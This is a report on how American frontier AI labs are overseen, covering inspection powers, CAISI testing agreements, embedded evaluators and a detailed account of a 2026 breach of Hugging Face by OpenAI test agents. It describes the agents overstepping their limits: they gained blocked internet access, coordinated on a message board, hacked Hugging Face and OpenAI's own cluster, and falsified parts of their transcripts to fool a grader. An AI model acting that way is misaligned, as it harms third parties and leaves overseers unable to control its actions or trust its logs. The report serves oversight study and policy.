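# Who oversees American frontier AI labs, and why no one can inspect them at will

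## What there is to inspect at an AI lab, and the kinds of power an overseer can hold

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. No single American agency supervises them. A Commerce Department office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests some of their models by agreement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state attorneys general can demand documents, California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, and nonprofit evaluators examine models under contract. As of early December 2026, none of these bodies has a standing right to inspect, meaning a legal power to examine a company's records, systems or premises at any reasonable time, without its consent and without first suspecting a violation. How useful such a right would be depends on what there is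 to inspect at a lab.

### Which companies count

There is no agreed definition of "frontier". California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier models, bases its definition on the amount of computation used in training. According to the archived copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The law places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", whose gross revenues, together with those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, instead call a system frontier if its performance is within a year of the state of the art. They prefer this definition because capability is more closely related to risk than the amount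 of computation is.

On either definition the group is small. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, California's SB 53 covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. But the law does not require companies to register, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, so officials have to work out for themselves which ones it covers. OpenAI is easy to identify. A company that trained a large model, used it only in-house and announced nothing would be harder to find, and officials cannot request records from a developer they do not know about.

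### Logs

Logs are a developer's stored records of what its models and staff did, including prompts, outputs, the calls a model made to outside tools, and the history of each training run. Brundage and colleagues list the records an auditor might want, including model transcripts, compute accounting (which jobs ran on which hardware, and whether the total matches what the company declared), approval emails, escalation threads and board minutes.

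Companies already publish a good deal about their models, mostly in "system cards", which describe a new model's properties and risks. A system card gives test results but, according to Brundage and colleagues, rarely the precise test conditions. Readers also cannot tell whether anyone softened or left out a bad result. The evaluation logs could settle both points by showing the prompts, the number of attempts and any unreported runs. Training records could reveal an unannounced model. The approval trail could show whether the safety team signed off freely or with a launch date already fixed.

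An overseer would probably read logs in the company's offices or on a monitored laptop the company supplies, under a confidentiality agreement. It is harder to tell what is missing. Brundage and colleagues suggest drawing random samples of logs, comparing private documents with public ones, and checking computing use against the models the company has disclosed. If a large block of chips ran for a month and no disclosed model accounts for it, the company would have to explain why.

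### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, so a lab has strong reasons to keep every copy under its control. "Access to the weights" therefore usually means permission to test them inside an environment that the company has secured.

Most outsiders can only query the model with its safeguards on, through an API, a connection that returns answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. An inspector can learn little from a refusal about what the model could do if those safeguards failed. To test that, the inspector needs a version without them or permission to fine-tune the model. Deeper access would let the inspector read activations, the intermediate values a model computes on the way to an answer.

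In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) examine how much deeper access helps an auditor. They cite an earlier exercise in which teams examined a model with a hidden objective. The team with the weights and the training data found the objective, while the team with only an API did not. Results were less uniform in the paper's own experiments, which used small neural networks, called probes, trained to act as auditors. The experiments varied how much access each probe had to the audited model's internals, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

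- In one task the probe had to detect whether a developer had swapped a model's real response for its response to some other input. Internal access was decisive.
- In another it had to catch lies told by four open-weight language models. The first internal layer opened to the probe made most of the difference. With kinds of lie that the probe had not trained on, further layers did not always help.
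- In the last it had to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. Here more queries and a larger probe mattered more than a look inside.

The researchers built small classifiers for the swapping and fairness tasks, so the numbers should not be applied to a frontier model. Still, the results are evidence that an inspector doesn't always need access to everything. They also suggest that outside testing is weakest on questions about deception, which are the ones people worry about most with frontier models.

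Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone run these tests without asking. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats that openness as a form of oversight in its own right. This oversight is only partial, because publishing the weights does not give outsiders access to the logs or the data centre.

### Facilities

Facilities are the offices where a lab's staff work and the data centres where it trains and runs its models. A visitor to a data centre can count the chips against what the company has declared and check who can reach the weights, physically or over the network. A visitor to the offices can interview engineers and sit in on a release decision. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but readers can't tell from the published procedures whether a developer follows them.

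*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, though it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. Brundage and colleagues place short-notice inspections of facilities in their highest grade of audit, which they call not yet feasible. This need not contradict the first rating, because that grade also requires tamper-evident logging across the whole infrastructure and destructive testing of sample chips, and it aims to rule out deliberate deception by a determined company. Inspectors could visit a building now, but they could not yet certify from the visit that the company was hiding nothing.

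Developers often train their models on cloud infrastructure that belongs to another company, so a right of entry that applies only to the developer might not cover that company's buildings.

### From publication to licence

An overseer can get at this material, or fail to, by six broad routes. The table runs roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Power | Who starts it | Who selects the material | What follows a refusal |
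|---|---|---|---|
| Published disclosure | A statute, or the company itself | The company | A penalty if a statute requires disclosure; otherwise only criticism |
| Duty to report | An incident, or a date in the calendar | The company | A penalty, if the authority finds out |
| Compulsory process | An agency, attorney general or congressional committee | The authority writes the demand; the company searches its own files | A court can order compliance |
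| Audit | Usually the company, sometimes because a statute says it must | Auditor and company, by contract | An unfavourable report or none; a penalty if a statute requires the audit |
| Standing inspection | The authority, at any reasonable time | The authority | The refusal is itself a violation |
| Licence | The company, by applying | The authority decides what the applicant must prove | No permission to train or release |

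With **disclosure and reporting**, the company itself writes the information it provides. Under SB 53 a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years, which at least preserves it for a later investigation. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

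Incident reports are due within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute defines an incident as death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage), or certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. Goyal and colleagues say the reporting duty did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

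**Compulsory process** lets the authority take the initiative. National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (2026) lists the Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and Congress as the likely sources of an inquiry, and says that one complaint, news report or whistleblower can bring several attorneys general in together. A congressional committee may ask for internal messages, safety tests and executive testimony. But investigators have to describe what they want, and outsiders often don't know which records exist. It is also easier to subpoena existing test results than to get a new test run.

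**Audit** ranks above the subpoena in this ordering, though one could reasonably put it below. A good audit reveals more, because the auditor can question staff and test the model as well as read documents. But Brundage and colleagues describe access that depends on bespoke contracts and lets developers influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. If a refusal is unjustified, they propose that auditors do what financial auditors do, which is draw an adverse inference and say so in the report. This puts pressure on the developer only if somebody reads the report and acts on it. Legislators can make audits compulsory, but they have hesitated. SB 53 once required independent audits from 2030, but the requirement was removed to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

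Bank supervisors have the power of **standing inspection**. They can review internal documents and interview employees at every level without opening an investigation, according to Wills in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. European authorities have similar powers over AI on paper, including unannounced visits and, under certain conditions, access to source code, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Wills favours standing inspection for frontier developers but concedes that supervisors may grow too deferential to the firms they watch, may use their discretion arbitrarily, and would become a target for hackers.

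**A licence** puts the burden on the company, which may not act until it has satisfied the authority. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a version in which a regulator authorises the release of a high-risk model after independent tests, which may include access to the weights, and can require more safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a similar system modelled on aircraft certification, with mandatory outside testing and an agency able to block or withdraw a model. He renewed the call on 30 November 2026 and extended it to training runs, according to the Axios article in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, since large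 labs can absorb the fixed costs and small firms cannot. Axios found no new law in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal in September.

### Distinctions that the scale hides

The power to investigate a lab doesn't by itself make an authority its overseer, though people often talk as if it does. An investigation that needs a trigger starts after something has gone wrong or someone has complained, and it tends to stay close to whatever triggered it. A standing power lets officials learn how a lab normally operates, and Wills expects them to hear of new capabilities while these are still known only inside the company. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a LessWrong post that builds on his work, also emphasizes continuity and identifies regulatory capture as the most worrying failure.

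However, the federal government can also compel information from companies that nobody suspects of wrongdoing. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) describes two such powers. One is the FTC's power to study an industry. The other, section 705 of the Defense Production Act, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", though the act, which dates from the Korean War, lapses unless Congress renews it. The Biden administration used section 705 in 2023 to make developers report on their training runs, the security of their weights and their safety tests. The companies supplied those reports, so the requirement fell far short of letting officials choose which logs to open.

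Whether an overseer needs a lab's consent is separate from how much it can see. An evaluator who works inside a lab by invitation may see far more than an attorney general with a subpoena, but the company can withdraw the invitation. A statute may also combine compulsion and consent by requiring a developer to hire an auditor but letting it choose the auditor and negotiate the scope. Much of the auditor's access then still depends on the developer's consent.

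The power to stop a model is separate from the power to look inside the company that made it. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts how Anthropic had to cut customers off from its latest models in June 2026 because the Commerce Department had invoked export controls. The restriction ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. Export controls let the department halt a product but gave its officials no right to read Anthropic's logs. A congressional committee can collect internal test results and question executives under oath, but it cannot by itself take a model off the market.

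## The Hugging Face breach and the outside evaluators OpenAI let in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The agents were copies of a model that carry out long tasks unaided, running commands and using software. OpenAI then invited three researchers from two nonprofits to read the agents' logs and question its staff. The researchers published far more about the agents' behaviour than any incident-reporting law would have revealed, but they worked within dates OpenAI had set and on questions it had agreed to.

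### From the first warning to the reports

The trouble began during training, two months before the break-in. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for other agents on an internal software service on 12 May, and on 26 May an agent gained internet access that OpenAI had meant to block. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. On 4 July heavy agent activity knocked the service offline, and the security team opened an incident the next day. The leaders handling it did not know about the agents' message board or grasp what it meant. They had the service rebuilt, which happened to wipe the messages, and the company resumed testing.

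The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to see what the models could do. By 8 July the agents were in contact again and back on the internet. On 10 July they found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed online. A day later they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and they kept widening their access until Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. They then turned to OpenAI's research network, where by 19 July they had full administrator access to a cluster of machines.

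Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff linked the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, and the company told Hugging Face and the public by 21 July. Hugging Face had therefore detected, stopped and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

The breach involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and an internal research model it never meant to release. The internal model did most of the damage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that another internal model, tested separately, gave itself administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

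In its first notice, OpenAI (2026) promised a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. It also brought in CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI published that report on 26 August, the same day the outside investigators published theirs.

### Six days on the premises

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do and how they might go wrong, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Greenblatt worked under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their investigation.

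The agreement OpenAI and the investigators reached on 29 July covered seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI asked for one of the seven, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May and most of the later intrusion into its own network.

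METR had published a more ambitious plan the day before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a study that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues initially got two days, and their scope excluded both the training causes and the remedies.

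On the first visit, which began that evening, the evaluators started with about 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI, each a full record of one agent's actions and reasoning. They asked for more and got about 200 others, along with some 1.2 million entries from the message board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but said they would go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that collecting everything would take substantial extra time, and invited them back for 5 and 6 August.

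On that visit, the investigators tested how complete their data was by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they held. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, this time selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. When the investigators ran their test again, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and believed they had found the agent behind six more.

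The investigators learned only on their third visit, which also gave them more data, that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If OpenAI had declined to have them back, they would have published an account based on less than a third of the activity, and it would probably have missed the falsification. They got the remaining data partly because they could measure what was missing, but they had no way to make OpenAI provide it.

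The outside evaluators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not search the company's systems themselves, and they could not run the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

### What they found

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and once it was under way, most agents that came across the board quickly joined in. The investigators searched the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

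The investigators concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated grader worked. Early commentary had assumed that they wanted to steal the answers to the test. Many agents had an impossible task, because the flaw they had to exploit could not be exploited. They had found a way to produce the right answer by cheating, but expected the grader to read their transcripts and fail them for it, a check that OpenAI had never switched on. According to OpenAI, the effort did not improve the agents' scores, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

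For anyone who might one day inspect a lab, the most important finding is that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified records of what an agent had done. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues caught were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents' recorded reasoning was about fooling the grader, not people. But the investigators say they can't rule out subtler falsification, which would have been harder to find. An inspector with an unlimited right to read logs would face the same difficulty. In October METR argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as critical security systems, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

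### What OpenAI held back, and what stayed unverified

OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. It removed some context on how the internal model was trained and some figures, citing intellectual property. It also limited the investigators to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in their private report. The two sides tried to agree on wording to tell readers where OpenAI had cut something. The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

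OpenAI staff also commented on successive drafts of the investigators' text between 2 and 24 August, and the investigators made corrections and changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

Several things remained beyond them:

- Agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in a way that mattered, but could not exclude it.
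- They took OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, though they noticed no sign of redaction.
- Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators could not be sure that they never lied.
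- The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had run its own investigation, and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

The last of these is the most serious gap for oversight. Outsiders can now say with some confidence how the agents behaved, but OpenAI itself wrote the fullest account of why a warning in May failed to reach the people handling the incident in July.

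### Why the law probably did not require a report

Arnold and Llerena (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, were less sure than Goyal and colleagues that the reporting duty did not apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, they wrote in July that OpenAI "might not be legally required to disclose this incident". They examined the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way.

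Three of the definition's four branches require kinds of harm that the breach did not cause. The fourth applies only if a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in doing so demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena think the second condition is arguably met, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They found the first harder to judge, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to conceal anything. The August findings strengthen the case for deception, since agents did falsify records of their actions. The point is still debatable, because the agents' target was a grading program. The third condition looks hardest to satisfy, because the breach cost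 Hugging Face some money but injured nobody, and the laws are meant to prevent mass casualties.

Even if all three conditions held, OpenAI would have had to supply little more than a date and a short summary. California required periodic summaries on internal use regardless of any incident.

Arnold and Llerena object that the laws have the order backwards, because officials often cannot tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an event points to a larger danger, until they have the details a report would give them. They want companies to report anything unexpected that reveals advanced capabilities in fields such as cyberattack or biology, or a failure of safety or security, whether or not anyone was harmed. They also want authorities to have the power to investigate further. They warn that, as things stand, a company that volunteers information will attract more scrutiny than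 one that keeps quiet.

Some of the questions they listed in July now have answers. OpenAI has explained how it detected the agents and admitted to earlier signs of trouble, and Wijk and colleagues have described the instructions the agents received. All of this became public because OpenAI chose to release it or let others do so.

### Embedded evaluators

The breach drew attention to METR's kind of work, and within weeks Anthropic and OpenAI were offering to make it permanent. On 12 September Amodei pledged that Anthropic would take in embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside a lab with continuing access to its systems or staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Both companies described access like an employee's. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control",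 and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence".

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that an evaluator might carry trade secrets to a rival. One idea discussed was having lab employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

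Anthropic's terms came out on 15 October and were better than those talks suggested. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can object to in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less access under a three-tier system, and those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish.

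OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four evaluators. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms.

| Evaluator | Lab | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Six staff; no veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Lowest tier; needs approval to publish |
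| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage; Anthropic pays |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, with redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
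| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to help monitor training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls well short of what Altman promised. The placements are short pilots, the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI notes that METR's assignment is narrower than the survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary pact signed in September that promised outside auditors, and does not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

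Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired make the same complaint. OpenAI told CNBC that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, embedded evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to.

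Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that all of these arrangements are voluntary. No American law requires either lab to keep an evaluator. OpenAI has little need to withdraw, since Transluce's and Apollo's engagements end after weeks or months unless the company agrees to more. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second, broader assessment in early 2027. Anthropic's announced terms specify what METR may see and publish, but do not make clear whether the company could end the placement early.

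### Are nonprofit evaluators good enough?

The outside evaluators have shown that they are skilled and quick. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee finished three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and METR says they found several new vulnerabilities. A METR researcher had done much the same at Anthropic in the spring. Wijk and colleagues were on OpenAI's premises eight days after the company admitted its role in the breach, and published four weeks later.

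Labs also show outside evaluators things they might fight to keep from a regulator. OpenAI gave the investigators the agents' raw reasoning and a version of its model without the usual cyber restrictions, so that it would not refuse to analyse the attack. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' participation. The labs' trust depends on evaluators keeping secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

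Evaluators need the labs' goodwill to work at all. Wijk and colleagues say they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims, and there is no reason to doubt them. But a bank examiner with a legal right of entry would not have to consider whether a damaging report might jeopardize future access. Anthropic has itself compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, though it concedes the parallel is imperfect.

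METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than some other evaluators. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face work, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. By contrast, Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays Faculty directly for its work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, Faculty's parent company. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's own criteria rule out shareholdings and financial or operational dependence, which is hard to reconcile with the choice of Faculty. Goodfire's closeness to OpenAI raises a similar worry. OpenAI reportedly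 considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Zvi thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work.

People can also become close by working side by side, and Anthropic and METR have taken some care over this. The six people at Anthropic work apart from METR's other researchers, even those with projects at the same company. But the team is small, and Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

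Evaluators also have no legal duty to the public comparable to a regulator's. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about the breach in September, but METR chooses which incidents to study, and its contracts affect what it can reveal. One contract that Reuters saw bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may disclose that OpenAI has refused to confirm something. METR has asked all developers to let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly and disclose what they could not see.

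Wijk and colleagues call their investigation an excellent precedent, but a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, with legislation to compel it after serious incidents if companies would not grant it themselves.

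## The Commerce Department: model testing by agreement and the June 2026 export order

CAISI, the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models for the federal government, also needs the labs' consent. It tests models under agreements that developers can leave at any time. But in June 2026 the department made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models within hours by applying export controls to them. CAISI's testers had little say in that decision.

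### A testing office without a statute

The Biden administration founded the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that works on measurement and technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it and shifted its emphasis from safety research to standards and national security, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order had by then told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

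No statute sets out CAISI's duties. It manages the testing agreements with American labs, evaluates foreign models and in theory coordinates other agencies on AI risk, but nobody in the government or at the labs is legally required to listen to it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. It has about $15 million to spend this year, $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which does similar work, has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The Next Web puts CAISI's staff at fewer than 200 but gives no source.

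CAISI's technical staff have a strong reputation, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI. But Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. The documents may understate CAISI's work, since the companies decide what goes into them.

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to his former employer, Anthropic. Burns had left a research job there, given up valuable stock and moved across the country to take the post. In May Commerce deleted the part of its website that described the newest testing agreements and gave no explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

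Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the office still had no permanent director, and former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, from the news aggregator Head Topics. Critics fear that political appointees could mute findings the industry dislikes. With no published assessments, outsiders would have trouble noticing if this happened.

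### What the agreements provide

Under their 2024 agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic let NIST see their major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in the spring of 2026. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and officials wanted to see the next such model before the public did. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit the administration's AI Action Plan, which puts CAISI in charge of assessing models for national security.

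CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards so that testers can find out whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack, or could act on its own in ways that are hard to control.

It is less clear whether CAISI ever receives a model's weights. Neither the Congressional Research Service nor The Next Web mentions a transfer of weights. The access they describe does not require one, since a company can let testers query a stripped-back version on its own servers, but their descriptions do not rule out deeper access. CAISI can download foreign models with published weights without any agreement.

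The agreements leave out a good deal:

- CAISI cannot delay or block a release. It has no subpoena power and cannot seek an injunction. A company that discovered a dangerous capability could lawfully keep the model from CAISI and release it anyway.
- The 2024 agreements made no provision for telling the public what the tests found.
- The published terms concern access to models. They give CAISI no right to enter a lab's offices or choose which of its logs to read.

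The focus on releases also matters because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was internal. CAISI has tested some unreleased models, but an agreement to share major models around their release date does not clearly entitle it to see one that will stay in-house.

In October CAISI responded to this kind of incident with ten voluntary practices for developers. It wrote them with the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects classified government systems, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian ones. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices include watching for unexpected activity by a lab's agents, shutting down unwanted activity, confirming that the agents are contained before letting them resume work, and notifying the government. The advice is apt, because OpenAI had resumed testing in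 July before it understood what its agents were doing.

CAISI also works with companies to develop tests. Its partnership with Scale AI, a firm that supplies data for training and testing models, has produced a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tried the questions on roughly 30 frontier models, which usually answered even when they identified this dual use. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn widely circulated tests and then score too well on them. Private tests also help government testers because labs cannot prepare for them.

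The Next Web suggests that the companies take part because they would rather cooperate than face legislation, and it regards the programme as protection against oversight as much as a form of it. This incentive works only if the threat of legislation is credible, and an administration that prefers light regulation makes it less so. Companies also have to consider what else the government might do to them, as Anthropic's experience in June showed.

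### From a reporting duty to a voluntary window

For a little over a year, frontier developers had to tell the federal government what they were doing. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was the basis for these compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act.

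Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* describes the revocation as a signal that he wanted lighter regulation. Because the duty came from a president's order, another president could end it with a signature. The voluntary testing agreements of 2024 outlasted this mandatory duty.

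Mythos prompted the administration to return to the subject. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs officials to develop classified tests of a model's ability to conduct cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

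The 30 days therefore end with the release to trusted partners, which may come before any public release. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note to clients from the lobbying firm BGR, called the cut a minor win for the technology industry but said companies still feared the voluntary system would become compulsory.

Trump gave the main tasks in designing the new scheme to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. Commerce, the department with the most experience testing frontier models, was only to be consulted, through the director of NIST. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet it.

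Nothing in the order's section on frontier models may be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", a limit that later became important. The Congressional Research Service warned that developers might decline to take part, that officials might define covered models too narrowly, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warned that hackers could target the sensitive details about models that federal systems would hold, and that participating companies might face probing questions about their architecture and training data.

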